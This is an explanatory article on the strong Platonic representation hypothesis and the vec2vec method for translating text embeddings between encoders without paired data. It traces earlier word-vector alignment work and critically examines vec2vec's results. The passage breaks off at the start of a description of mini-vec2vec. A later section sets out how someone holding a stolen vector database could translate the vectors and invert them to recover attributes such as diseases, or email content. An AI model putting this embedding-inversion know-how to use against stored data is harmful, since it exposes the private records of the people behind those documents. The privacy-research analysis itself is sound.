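# The strong Platonic representation hypothesis and vec2vec embedding translation

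## Before 2025: aligning word vectors and the Platonic representation hypothesis

The strong Platonic representation hypothesis concerns text-embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It is the conjecture that such models arrive at the same underlying geometry even when their designs and training data differ, and that a program can learn this geometry well enough to translate one model's numbers into another's without examples of the same text embedded by both. Jha, Zhang and colleagues proposed it in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), along with vec2vec, a method for doing the translation. They drew on earlier attempts to align word vectors from different languages, and on a 2024 argument by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that many kinds of neural networks are converging.

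### Embeddings and why they do not match

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, produced by a model called an encoder. Most of the encoders that Jha and colleagues used produce 768 numbers per text. A good encoder puts texts with similar meanings close together, so a search engine can find relevant documents by looking for vectors near the query's vector.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

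cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and the bottom line is the product of the two vectors' lengths. Vectors pointing the same way score 1, perpendicular vectors score 0 and opposite vectors score −1.

Suppose an encoder with only two numbers per text gives (3, 4) for "the dog barked" and (4, 3) for "the puppy yapped". The dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Now suppose a second encoder has learned the same arrangement, but turned by 90 degrees. It gives (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), and their similarity is again 0.96. But the dot product of the two encoders' vectors for "the dog barked" is −12 + 12 = 0, so by this measure the vectors are unrelated, even though they represent the same sentence.

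Real encoders differ in much this way. Training starts from random weights and runs through the data in random order, and the usual objectives don't favour one orientation over another. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) note in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* that algorithms estimate word vectors relative to one another, which leaves the overall rotation undetermined. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, compared two well-known sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, on about 20,000 English words. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01. When they instead described each word by its similarities to 300 anchor words present in both sets, the average rose to 0.86. The two sets had similar but not identical shapes, since the lists of a word's ten nearest neighbours still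 differed a good deal between them.

Some pairs of encoders start out closer together than this. Jha and colleagues compared raw embeddings of the same texts and got a mean cosine similarity of −0.03 for the encoders Granite and GTR, but 0.68 for GTE and E5. GTE and E5 are both built on the pretrained network BERT, and this shared starting point evidently leaves their embedding spaces with much of their orientation in common. A successful translation between GTE and E5 is therefore weak evidence that independent models converge.

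### Matching by shape alone

The anchor words in Moschella and colleagues' experiment are an example of paired data, in which both encoders embed the same inputs and the matches are known. Given enough pairs, ordinary regression can find a map between the spaces. Unpaired data consists of two sets of vectors, and it is unknown which vector in one set, if any, corresponds to a given vector in the other, so it is not obvious that a map can be found.

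A triangle shows why it can. Its corners are A, B and C, with AB = 3, AC = 4 and BC = 5. Someone turns a copy through an unknown angle and relabels its corners P, Q and R. Measuring the copy gives PQ = 5, PR = 4 and QR = 3. The sides of length 3 and 4 meet at A in the original and at R in the copy, so R corresponds to A. By the same reasoning, Q corresponds to B and P to C. Only one of the six ways to pair the corners fits the distances.

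With an equilateral triangle, all six pairings of corners fit. The copy has the right shape, but measuring distances can't identify which corner is which. With an isosceles triangle, two pairings fit.

As with the 3-4-5 triangle, an unlabelled list of distances fixes the shape of the vast majority of larger point sets, up to rotation, reflection and relabelling. Boutin and Kemper (2003) proved this in *On Reconstructing n-Point Configurations from the Distribution of Distances or Areas*. There are exceptions among sets of four or more points.

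Matching without pairs therefore works only if the clouds share a shape and that shape is not symmetrical. For embeddings, the shared shape is only approximate, and the two clouds may come from different texts, so a method has to compare their overall form and cannot count on finding an exact partner for each point. It also has to search for the right pairing, which caused much of the trouble in the early work. Three points allow 6 pairings, ten allow more than 3.6 million, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of words.

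### Word vectors, 2013 to 2018

Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, used word vectors, which a small network learns by predicting which words occur near each other. They plotted the vectors for the numbers one to five and a few animals in English and Spanish, rotated the plots by hand, and saw similar arrangements. They explained the similarity by proposing that languages share concepts grounded in the real world, such as a cat being smaller than a dog. This explanation contains much of the Platonic representation hypothesis, which appeared eleven years later.

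To turn the resemblance into a translator, they built a seed dictionary from the 5,000 most frequent source words and their translations from Google Translate. They then looked for the matrix W that minimises the sum of |Wxᵢ − zᵢ|², where xᵢ is the vector of a source word and zᵢ the vector of its translation. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by W and picked the nearest word in the target language. With vectors trained on several billion words of news text, the right Spanish word came first for 53% of English test words and in the top five for 75%. The "almost 90%" in the paper's abstract is for the roughly half of test words with the highest confidence scores. They counted synonyms as errors, so these figures underestimate the accuracy. The linear map worked as well as the neural network classifiers they tried.

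Later researchers restricted W to orthogonal maps, meaning rotations and reflections, which leave every distance and angle unchanged. This improved accuracy and gave an exact formula for the best W, known as the Procrustes solution. If the columns of X and Y are the paired vectors and UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ, then W = UVᵀ.

*Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) aligned word vectors without a bilingual dictionary. Its method, released as the software MUSE, begins with adversarial training. A classifier called the discriminator learns to tell mapped source vectors from real target vectors, while the map W is trained to make it fail. If the discriminator does no better than chance, the two clouds of vectors overlap. MUSE then builds a dictionary from frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages,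 and uses it to compute the Procrustes solution. The final lookup corrects for "hubs", vectors that are close to a great many others and would otherwise be returned as the translation of too many words.

The method ranked the correct word first 83.3% of the time when translating from Spanish into English, compared with 82.9% for a map fitted with a real 5,000-word dictionary. From English into Chinese, it scored 32.5%, compared with 42.7% for the dictionary-fitted map. The conditions were fairly favorable, since the vectors for every language came from the same algorithm trained on Wikipedia. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) found that success depended heavily on the language pair, how comparable the two bodies of text were, and the embedding algorithm's settings.

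### A map that existed and that training could not find

Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, removed language differences by aligning English with English. They drew two non-overlapping samples from English Wikipedia, each a tenth of the whole and more than 400 million words long, and made 300-dimensional word vectors with five algorithms: CBOW, GloVe, FastText and two variants from the Hyperwords toolkit. They then ran MUSE on these vectors and scored it on 1,500 test words.

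MUSE matched between 99.2% and 99.7% of the words correctly when the same algorithm had produced both sets of vectors, even though the sets came from different samples of text. It scored 0.000 for all ten pairs of different algorithms, and the score stayed at zero when a match anywhere in the top ten counted as correct.

Hartmann and colleagues fitted an orthogonal map for each of the same ten pairs using a 5,000-word seed dictionary, and accuracy was between 96.7% and 99.9%. A good map therefore existed every time, but adversarial training did not find it. This ruled out the obvious explanation that different algorithms produce different shapes. Centring the vectors and scaling them to equal length did not help, and neither did using the same text for both algorithms. Hartmann and colleagues suggested, as a plausible explanation, that the search failed because the discriminator quickly learned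 to separate the two sets of vectors and the map then got stuck in a poor local solution. They called the work a challenge to the community.

In an appendix, Conneau and colleagues report that MUSE aligned English vectors that different algorithms had learned from the same text, but worked less well when the text differed. This is nearly the reverse of what Hartmann and colleagues later found, and they do not discuss the discrepancy. The safest reading is that adversarial alignment was fragile in ways nobody had identified.

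Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2019), in *Comparing Unsupervised Word Translation Methods Step by Step*, examined the search more closely on six difficult languages paired with English. They moved maps from the adversarial step in a straight line towards the Procrustes solution. Translation accuracy began to rise at once, but the discriminator's error hardly changed until the map was almost there, so it gave no training signal along that path. They also scaled all vectors to length 1, which puts them on a sphere and removes part of the cloud's distinctive shape. For Finnish, failed runs rose from one in ten to all ten, while alignment with a dictionary was unaffected. This is a milder version of the equilateral triangle problem, in which reducing asymmetry harms only the methods that lack pairs.

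Comparing distances directly did not solve the problem either. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied the approach from the triangle example on a large scale, searching for the pairing of words that best matches the distances within one language to those within the other. Their method matched the best existing results on standard tests, but it failed in every run on the six difficult languages, where adversarial training, though unstable, sometimes succeeded.

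The encoders that vec2vec later translated between differ in architecture and training data. Given these earlier results, there was no strong reason to expect an adversarial method to work on them, even if their embeddings had a shared shape.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from MIT, proposes that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as text or images) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the things outside. The hypothesis is that images and texts are like these shadows, and that models learning from either one recover the same world behind them.

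Comparing coordinates cannot test this, as the example of the rotated encoder shows. Huh and colleagues instead measure what the researcher Ilia Sucholutsky called "the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). They take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and list each item's ten nearest neighbours within each model. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists. If a picture and its caption have four neighbours in common, that item scores 0.4. Two unrelated lists would score about 0.01 by chance. The measurement requires paired data, meaning that each caption must be matched to its picture.

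The main experiment compared five vision models with 11 language models of various sizes. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbour lists agreed with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, which is well above chance but means that fewer than two neighbours in ten agreed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

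Within vision alone they compared 78 models, and those that solved more of a standard set of tasks resembled each other more.

The result depends heavily on the measure. Huh and colleagues first tried centered kernel alignment, a common score that uses all the distances at once, and saw only a very weak trend. The trend became clearer as they restricted the comparison to closer neighbours. They defend this restriction by arguing that the distance between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. But two spaces can agree on near neighbours without sharing an overall shape, and an orthogonal map between them requires the distant relations to agree as well. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examines these measurements.

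Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence:

- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations are good for a thousand tasks than for ten, so training on more tasks and more data leaves fewer possible solutions.
- **Model capacity.** If a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it, and large models of different design should then end up near the same point.
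- **Simplicity bias.** Deep networks tend towards simple ways of fitting their data, and a larger model has a stronger tendency, which narrows the choice further.

They also work out the end point in an idealised world. When a model learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs, the dot product of the embeddings of a and b at its optimum equals log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability of seeing a and b together. The logarithm measures how much more often the two co-occur than chance would predict. If every image and every text corresponds to exactly one event in the world, these probabilities are the same for images and texts, so the dot products are also the same, up to the constant. Two sets of vectors with identical dot products can differ only by an orthogonal map. In this ideal case, the two models' embeddings would have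 the same shape in different orientations, as with the rotated encoder.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is strong. Models that receive different information cannot converge fully. For example, a description leaves out part of the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and a picture cannot quite convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The researchers found that longer and more detailed captions made the language and vision models agree more closely. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher who advised three of the four authors, thinks they are wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that Wikipedia pictures and their captions contain similar information by design, while most data in the world does not translate so easily.

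Huh and colleagues also concede that robotics did not show the same convergence, and that a system built for one narrow task may not converge with other models. Some of the resemblance between models may also come from their developers, who often aim for human-like behaviour and choose designs that suit the same hardware.

One implication listed in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is that convergence could let researchers find maps between domains without paired data. The paper mentions this as a possible reason why unpaired translation had already worked for images and for languages, but does not test it. A year later, Jha and colleagues tested it with text encoders.

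## May 2025: the strong hypothesis and how vec2vec works

In the strong hypothesis, Jha and colleagues conjecture that neural networks which share a training objective and a modality arrive at a "universal latent space", a common system of coordinates underneath their different outputs, even if their designs and training data differ. They add that a program can learn to translate between the networks' representations "without any pairwise correspondence", meaning without paired data. They presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

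This is a stronger claim than the original Platonic representation hypothesis because it includes translation between embedding spaces. Huh and colleagues claimed that representations are becoming more alike, and even a modest overlap between lists of nearest neighbours supports that claim if it grows as models improve. For translation without paired examples, the two clouds of vectors must share an overall shape that is not symmetrical, as in the triangle example. Training must also be able to find the match, which it failed to do in Hartmann and colleagues' tests with word vectors.

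In another respect the strong hypothesis is narrower. Huh and colleagues expected convergence across different objectives and between images and text, while the formal statement here keeps both objective and modality fixed. (Jha and colleagues describe the earlier conjecture as one about vision models, which undersells it.)

On their project page, Jha and colleagues drop the condition about objectives and write that all encoders "learn nearly the same representations". Experiments on seven encoders cannot establish a claim about all encoders. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, Jack Morris (John X. Morris in the paper) suggested a narrower scope, covering only models that are large enough and trained well enough on text and images from the internet. It is also disputed whether text encoders' training data differ meaningfully.

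### One embedding's path through vec2vec

Suppose someone has a collection of vectors but neither the original texts nor the encoder that produced the vectors. They know only a general fact about the texts, such as that they are in English. They can also run a second encoder on any text. For each vector they have, they want to find the vector that the second encoder would have produced from the same text.

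In one example, the unknown encoder is GTR, which is built on the pretrained network T5, and the known one is the BERT-based GTE. A GTR vector of 768 numbers first goes through an input adapter, A₁, a small neural network used only for GTR vectors. A shared network, T, which handles vectors from both encoders, turns the adapter's output into the text's vector in the latent space. An output adapter for GTE, B₂, then converts this latent vector into a 768-number vector in GTE's space.

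The full translation from GTR to GTE is F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))), and F₂ translates from GTE to GTR. If the latent vector goes to GTR's output adapter instead, the result should be the original vector. This reconstruction is R₁(x) = B₁(T(A₁(x))), and R₂ does the same for GTE.

Each trained vec2vec translates between one pair of encoders. The main experiments used five encoders and therefore ten separate networks, each with its own latent space. The results show that every pair has a common space, but not that all five encoders share a single one.

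### Four losses and the errors they prevent

Training adjusts all these networks at once to reduce a weighted sum of losses. None of the losses requires matched pairs of GTR and GTE vectors. Below, x is a vector from the first encoder, y is a vector from the second, and E is the average over the training data.

The adversarial loss works as in MUSE. Here D₂(v) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that v is a real GTE embedding. In the standard form, the discriminator maximises this quantity and the translator minimises it:

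E[log D₂(y)] + E[log(1 − D₂(F₁(x)))]

This prevents translations from falling outside the region that GTE's text embeddings occupy. A second discriminator does the same for translations into GTR's space, and others act on the latent vectors so that the two encoders' distributions overlap there too.

The reconstruction loss is

E|R₁(x) − x|² + E|R₂(y) − y|²

The reconstruction loss prevents the adapters and the shared network from discarding information. If two different texts had the same latent vector, no output adapter could rebuild both original embeddings.

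The cycle-consistency loss applies the same idea to a journey through the other encoder's space:

E|F₂(F₁(x)) − x|² + E|F₁(F₂(y)) − y|²

Without it, the translator could satisfy the discriminator by sending many different texts to a few realistic-looking GTE vectors.

These three losses can all be low even when the translation is seriously wrong. Suppose that texts about dogs and texts about tax are equally common, and that the translator maps each group to where the other belongs. The outputs are still realistic GTE vectors, and if F₂ reverses the swap, every vector also returns to its starting point.

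Vector space preservation is meant to rule this out. In an earlier version of the paper, Jha and colleagues compare dot products within a batch before and after translation, averaging this quantity over all pairs i and j:

(xᵢ · xⱼ − F₁(xᵢ) · F₁(xⱼ))² + (yᵢ · yⱼ − F₂(yᵢ) · F₂(yⱼ))²

If a text about dogs and one about wolves have a dot product of 0.9 in GTR's space, and translation reduces it to 0.2, that pair adds 0.7², or 0.49, to the loss. Only an orthogonal map preserves every dot product, and finding the one that fits the target space is a much larger version of the triangle problem.

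The January 2026 version has a different formula, whose first term compares xᵢ · xⱼ, a dot product of real GTR vectors, with F₂(yᵢ) · F₂(yⱼ), a dot product of translations of unrelated texts. Taken literally, this cannot preserve the relations between particular texts. When the two batches are unrelated, the squared difference is smallest on average if every translated dot product equals the mean dot product in the target space. The formula would preserve individual relations only if xᵢ and yᵢ came from the same text, which would make them paired data. Anyone rebuilding vec2vec from the paper needs to know which version they have.

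### Results on Wikipedia text

The training text came from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. For each pair of encoders, the team drew two disjoint sets of 1 million passages, each 64 tokens (word pieces) long, and gave one set to each encoder. Both sets came from the same corpus, so they covered the same topics in about the same proportions. This makes it easier to match the two clouds of embeddings by shape than if, for example, one set contained news and the other contained contracts.

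The team tested on 65,536 passages in batches of 8,192. They translated each passage's embedding and ranked the real target embeddings in its batch by closeness to the translation. Top-1 accuracy is the share of translations for which the correct embedding ranked first.

The researchers compared vec2vec with two baselines, untranslated vectors and optimal transport. Optimal transport matches two sets of points with the least total mismatch. For each test, they tried several optimal transport algorithms and reported the one with the best mean rank. This baseline had an advantage because it received both encoders' embeddings of the same texts and only had to pair them.

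Five encoders make 20 directed pairs. Six of these pairs are among GTE, E5 and Stella, which are all built on BERT. The other 14 join encoders with different backbones, since GTR is built on T5 and Granite on RoBERTa. The table gives the range of top-1 accuracy in each group. It also includes two further tests, on 800 tweets and 8,192 medical records, which used the translators trained on Natural Questions.

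| Test text | Encoder pairs | Untranslated | Optimal transport | vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 6 with shared backbone | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Natural Questions | 14 across backbones | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Tweets | 6 with shared backbone | 0.89–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Tweets | 14 across backbones | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.53–1.00 |
| Medical records | 6 with shared backbone | 0.59–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46–1.00 |
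| Medical records | 14 across backbones | 0.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.01–0.60 |

The six shared-backbone pairs provide almost no evidence for or against the hypothesis, because their vectors match nearly perfectly before translation. Translating from GTE to E5 actually worsened the mean rank, from 1.00 to 5.19.

The main evidence comes from the 14 other pairs, and it is strong on Natural Questions. With vec2vec, the correct embedding ranked first among 8,192 candidates at least 82% of the time for every pair, and its mean rank was never worse than 2.9. Optimal transport's mean ranks were between about 2,660 and 3,890, compared with 4,096 for chance, so it found a faint signal in the shapes of the embedding spaces but matched almost nothing correctly.

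Morris could not explain why adversarial training did so much better than optimal transport, and called this "the part that feels like magic" on Hacker News.

### Cosine similarity as a misleading score

Jha and colleagues also report the mean cosine similarity between each translation and its correct target. They mention values as high as 0.96 in their introduction, but the highest in their main results is 0.92, for translation from Stella to GTE, two models that share a backbone. Between models with different backbones, the highest is 0.87.

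From GTR to GTE, vec2vec scored 0.87 and optimal transport scored 0.85. Their top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct embedding ranked first, differed much more, at 0.93 for vec2vec and 0.00 for optimal transport. From GTR to E5, both methods scored 0.83, but top-1 accuracy was 0.84 for vec2vec and 0.00 for optimal transport.

The reason is that GTE's vectors all point in roughly similar directions. In a separate test, translating into GTE from the image-and-text encoder CLIP, the baseline's matches were no better than random but still had a mean cosine of 0.72, so two GTE vectors for unrelated texts have a cosine of about 0.72. A translator that always returned the average of all GTE vectors would score about 0.85, because for vectors of length 1, the mean cosine with their average is the square root of the mean cosine between them. Optimal transport also scored 0.85, and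 its output is a weighted average of candidate vectors.

A method can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.85 when translating into GTE's space by matching only the overall distribution of GTE embeddings, without using any information about the text. Top-1 accuracy and mean rank are more reliable measures.

A translation can be closer to the right vector than to any other without being very close to it. For translations from Granite to GTR, top-1 accuracy was 0.99, but the mean cosine similarity was 0.80, an angle of about 37 degrees. That is close enough to identify a text among thousands of candidates, but some way from the "nearly the same representations" described on the project page.

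### Medical records, CLIP and Qwen

Performance held up fairly well on tweets, although from GTR to E5 top-1 accuracy fell to 0.53 among only 800 candidates. On medical records it was very uneven. Granite to GTR scored 0.60, but ten of the 14 cross-backbone pairs scored below 0.25, and two of those scored 0.01. Even in those two cases the mean rank was well ahead of chance, at about 1,030 and 1,410, so the translations kept some information about the text. (Part of it is recoverable, which matters for stolen databases.)

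Translation also made matching less accurate on medical records when the encoders shared a backbone. Untranslated E5 vectors matched their GTE counterparts 98% of the time, compared with 60% for translated ones. The map that vec2vec learned from Wikipedia text was evidently less general than the existing similarity between the two embedding spaces. On their project page, Jha and colleagues conclude from the tests on unfamiliar text that the shared structure is a fundamental property of text embeddings. The medical results fit that conclusion poorly, at least for the structure that vec2vec captured.

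The CLIP experiments go beyond the formal hypothesis, because CLIP was trained partly on images. Translating CLIP's text embeddings into other models' spaces gave top-1 accuracies ranging from 0.00 for GTE to 0.72 for Granite. The best accuracy for translating into CLIP's space was 0.35. Jha and colleagues also translated Granite's caption embeddings into CLIP's space and used them to search 5,000 images embedded by CLIP. The correct image was in the top 16 results for 23% of captions, compared with 75% when CLIP embedded the captions itself. This is a respectable result for a translator trained only on text.

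The score of zero for CLIP to GTE probably reflects failed training, not a lack of shared geometry. CLIP to Stella scored 0.61, and Stella's vectors match GTE's almost perfectly without translation, so going from CLIP to GTE by way of Stella should match many texts correctly. This looks like the failure Hartmann and colleagues found with word vectors.

The team tried one much larger encoder, Qwen, which has 4 billion parameters, about 37 times as many as GTE. Top-1 accuracy was 0.92 from GTE to Qwen and 0.88 in the other direction, among 1,024 candidates instead of 8,192. These results are encouraging for encoders so different in size and design, but they come from a single pair, which took 20 days to train.

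### Lucky seeds and the data requirement

The published scores come from the best of several training runs, each with different random starting weights. To find out how much this mattered, Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators from different seeds for a related pair of encoders and 15 for an unrelated pair. They counted a run as converged if it reached 80% top-1 accuracy within ten passes through the data. For the related pair, 14 runs converged and the last got to 72%. For the unrelated pair, only three did. (The paper labels both pairs E5 to GTE, so it is unclear which unrelated pair they used.)

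If three in 15 is typical, translating between unrelated encoders takes about five attempts per success. A full run took the team between one and seven days. They warn in the README for the released code, *Vec2Vec*, that training is very unstable, especially across backbones, and may need several seeds.

Someone who holds only unlabelled vectors would also have to recognise which training run had worked. Jha and colleagues do not state how they chose the best initialisation. In the seed experiment they used top-1 accuracy, which can only be calculated if the correct pairs are known. If they selected the published translators in the same way, they used paired data for selection, though not for training.

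This would barely weaken the hypothesis itself. Choosing one run from a handful adds only a few bits of information, far too little to specify a map between 768-dimensional spaces, so the spaces would still have to share their geometry. It matters more for the practical claim that an outsider could translate embeddings unaided. Such a person might be able to choose a run without pairs. Hartmann and colleagues found that the discriminator's error changed sharply only near the correct map, so a sudden change during training could indicate success. The vec2vec paper does not test a selection rule like this.

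Removing any one of the components that the team tested reduced top-1 accuracy to 0. Accuracy was 0.01 with 10,000 embeddings from the source encoder and 0.81 with 50,000. On Hacker News, Morris wrote that "at least a few thousand" vectors were enough to decode any embeddings, which is optimistic given the paper's figures.

### Whether vec2vec was the first

Jha and colleagues call vec2vec the first method to translate text embeddings between spaces without paired data. Several Hacker News readers objected. One, oofbey, pointed out that people were aligning embeddings without supervision around 2016. Another, jackpirate, who had worked on translation without aligned text, complained that the paper gave this literature about four lines. The paper also lacked a comparison with two well-known tools, vecmap and fastText's alignment code, which jackpirate expected to work quite well on the problem.

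Morris agreed to cite both and replied that the team had tried the methods in a standard optimal transport library. Morris added that many of the older tools need a seed dictionary and that adversarial methods would probably still win. Jackpirate answered that the older tools include refinements that plain optimal transport lacks, so beating plain optimal transport did not show that vec2vec would beat those tools.

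A commenter called austinpilot defended the claim that vec2vec was first on different grounds, writing, "It's generation, not matching." By this account, earlier methods match two existing sets of vectors for the same items, while vec2vec generates a new vector for a text that nobody has embedded in the target space. Jha and colleagues make the same distinction in the paper.

The distinction holds for optimal transport but not for MUSE. MUSE's matrix maps any source vector into the target space, whether or not it has a counterpart there. MUSE and vec2vec still differ in their training data. Two vocabularies largely contain the same words or their translations, so most word vectors in one set have a true counterpart in the other. The two sets of a million passages used to train vec2vec had none in common. A fair version of the claim is that vec2vec was the first method shown to translate embeddings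 of whole passages between encoders when the training texts did not overlap.

Vec2vec built on existing techniques. In *Unsupervised Word Translation*, Mohiuddin and Joty (2020) had already moved two languages' word vectors into a latent space where their shapes were more alike. They trained a map in that space against a discriminator, with a cycle-consistency loss that penalized differences between a vector and the result of mapping it to the other language and back.

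The comparison that jackpirate asked for might have favored either vec2vec or the older tools. MUSE had scored zero on English vectors from different algorithms, which suggests that the older tools might have failed here too. But *mini-vec2vec* (2025) later matched or exceeded vec2vec's results with a linear map. It picks tentative pairs and refines them, much as MUSE does after its adversarial step.

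## 2025: what leaked embeddings reveal, and a cheaper translator

Companies that run chatbots or search tools over their own documents often store the documents' embeddings in a vector database. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) describe a common assumption that these vectors protect privacy because they capture a text's meaning and discard its wording. The security policy of Cursor, an AI code editor, acknowledged that researchers had reversed some embeddings but said that current attacks relied on access to the model. When vec2vec came out, Morris quoted that passage on Hacker News and replied, "This is no longer the case."

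### Stolen vectors from an unknown encoder

Jha and colleagues consider a thief who has copied a database of unidentified vectors. The thief cannot query the encoder that produced them and knows little more than the documents' language, but wants to learn whatever they can about the contents.

Earlier attacks required more access. In 2023 Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues introduced vec2text, which trains a language model on texts paired with their embeddings from the target encoder. The model drafts a text from a stolen embedding, embeds the draft with the same encoder, compares the two vectors and revises the draft. According to Elaasar and Lopes, vec2text's best setting recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. They ran it on texts of 60 to 80 characters embedded with OpenAI's commercial encoder text-embedding-3-small. It recovered 47% of health-related instructions and 25% of general ones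 word for word, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. In 2025 Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov published an inversion method that needs no separate training for each encoder but still requires access to one.

Translation avoids this requirement. Once the thief has translated the stolen vectors into the space of an encoder they can run, they can apply any tool built for that encoder. Jha and colleagues tried two, attribute inference and inversion.

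### Diseases and tweet topics

For attribute inference, the team embedded a list of labels with the known encoder and ranked them by cosine similarity to each translated vector. They used 8,192 hospital records, with 2,673 disease descriptions as the labels. A record counted as a success if any of the ten closest descriptions was correct.

They compared the results with two baselines. One compared the stolen vectors with the labels without translating them. The other used a single encoder for both records and labels, which the thief in this scenario cannot do. The table gives six of the 20 directed pairs. Its last column has two scores because the single encoder can be either one in the pair.

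| Translation | Untranslated | vec2vec | Right encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTE | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.76 and 1.00 |
| GTR to GTE | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.88 and 1.00 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.88 and 0.97 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.97 and 0.88 |
| GTE to E5 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1.00 and 0.97 |
| Stella to GTE | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 and 1.00 |

Granite to GTE was the best of the 14 pairs with different backbones. Translation raised the average score for these 14 pairs from 0.09 to 0.20, roughly doubling the thief's success but leaving it far below what the right encoder allows. For all six pairs with a shared backbone, the untranslated vectors did better, so a thief whose own encoder happened to be related to the unknown one would lose information by using vec2vec.

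The scores are also weaker evidence of leaks about individual patients than they may appear. A record can have several diseases and the thief gets ten guesses, so even guesses based on untranslated vectors from an unrelated encoder succeeded up to 20% of the time. Jha and colleagues don't report how often a fixed list of ten common diagnoses would have succeeded, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.36 comes from information about a particular record.

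For tweets, the attacker had one guess at each tweet's topic, out of 19 options. Accuracy was 0.24 to 0.37 with translation between different backbones and 0.04 to 0.22 without it. The right encoder reached only 0.24 to 0.34, so translation didn't reduce accuracy here. But this test is too crude to detect much loss, since even the right encoder gets about two tweets in three wrong.

### Emails and a lenient judge

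Jha and colleagues translated the embeddings of 50 Enron emails and then applied Zhang and colleagues' inversion method. They report that, with the best pair of encoders, the output revealed information for 80% of the emails. The best figure for tweets was 67%.

The judge was GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. It was given the original email and the reconstruction, and had to answer yes or no to whether the reconstruction leaked "any information about the original email". This is a very lenient test, because a reconstruction that got the general subject right but every name, date and figure wrong could still get a yes.

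The published examples suggest that the output often preserved the topic of the original text. An email with the subject "Enron Bashing on Frontline" became "Some emails discussing NROn Employee/s Complaint To the Public". A notice that an expense report was ready for approval became a line about an "upcoming expense statement". Jha and colleagues also found names, dates, financial information and lunch orders in the output.

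The paper describes no control for the GPT-4o judge, such as showing it each reconstruction next to a different email and counting how often it still said yes. Enron emails have much in common, so a vague sentence about trades or reports could match many of them. The 80% figure shows that some content survives translation for some encoder pairs, but it doesn't measure how often serious leaks occur.

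Jha and colleagues write on their project page that vector databases reveal "(almost) as much as their inputs". This fairly describes vec2text when it has access to the right encoder, but it greatly overstates the results for translated vectors.

One likely reason for the vagueness is that inversion requires a very accurate vector. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, added slight random noise to GTR embeddings before running vec2text. If the noise was independent in each of the 768 numbers, the noisy vectors still had a cosine of about 0.96 with the originals. Yet the overlap between the original and recovered texts, where 1 means the same words, fell from 0.69–0.98, depending on the dataset, to 0.36–0.44. Vec2vec's translations between different backbones are less accurate than those noisy vectors, with mean cosines of 0.74 to 0.87.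 Zhang and colleagues' method may tolerate more error than vec2text, but better translation would probably make the recovered text more precise.

### What the thief would be missing

In the threat model, the thief's only vectors from the unknown encoder are the stolen ones. The experiments were easier, because the translators trained on Wikipedia embeddings from both encoders. Someone who stole a hospital's database would have no Wikipedia embeddings from the hospital's encoder, so they would have to train on the stolen medical vectors and their own encoder's embeddings of public text that seemed similar.

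Training on medical vectors might work better on medical records than training on Wikipedia, which transferred poorly. But the thief has to guess what the documents are about. If the substitute text the thief trains on covers other topics, or the same topics in other proportions, the two sets of vectors will be harder to match, as Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić found with word vectors. Jha and colleagues always drew both training sets from the same corpus, so their results don't show how much mismatch vec2vec can tolerate.

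The size of the database also matters, because vec2vec needed far more than the few thousand vectors Morris had suggested. The team's test of different data sizes was realistic in one respect, because it reduced only the source encoder's data and kept a million vectors for the target. A thief might likewise have a small database but be able to embed any amount of public text.

Few public tests of unpaired translation use commercial encoders. The company Dejan tried vec2vec on Google's Gemini encoder in a post called *Live Blog*, but used only 39 samples, far too few to judge the method. Elaasar and Lopes's work on OpenAI and Mistral encoders assumes that the attacker can query them, so it doesn't test translation.

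### A translator that runs on a laptop

In October 2025 Guy Dar, an independent researcher, replaced vec2vec's neural networks with a single matrix. The method in *mini-vec2vec* has no discriminator and works as follows:

1. Subtract the mean from each set of vectors and scale every vector to length 1. The mean accounts for roughly 30% to 70% of a vector's length and is the same for every text.
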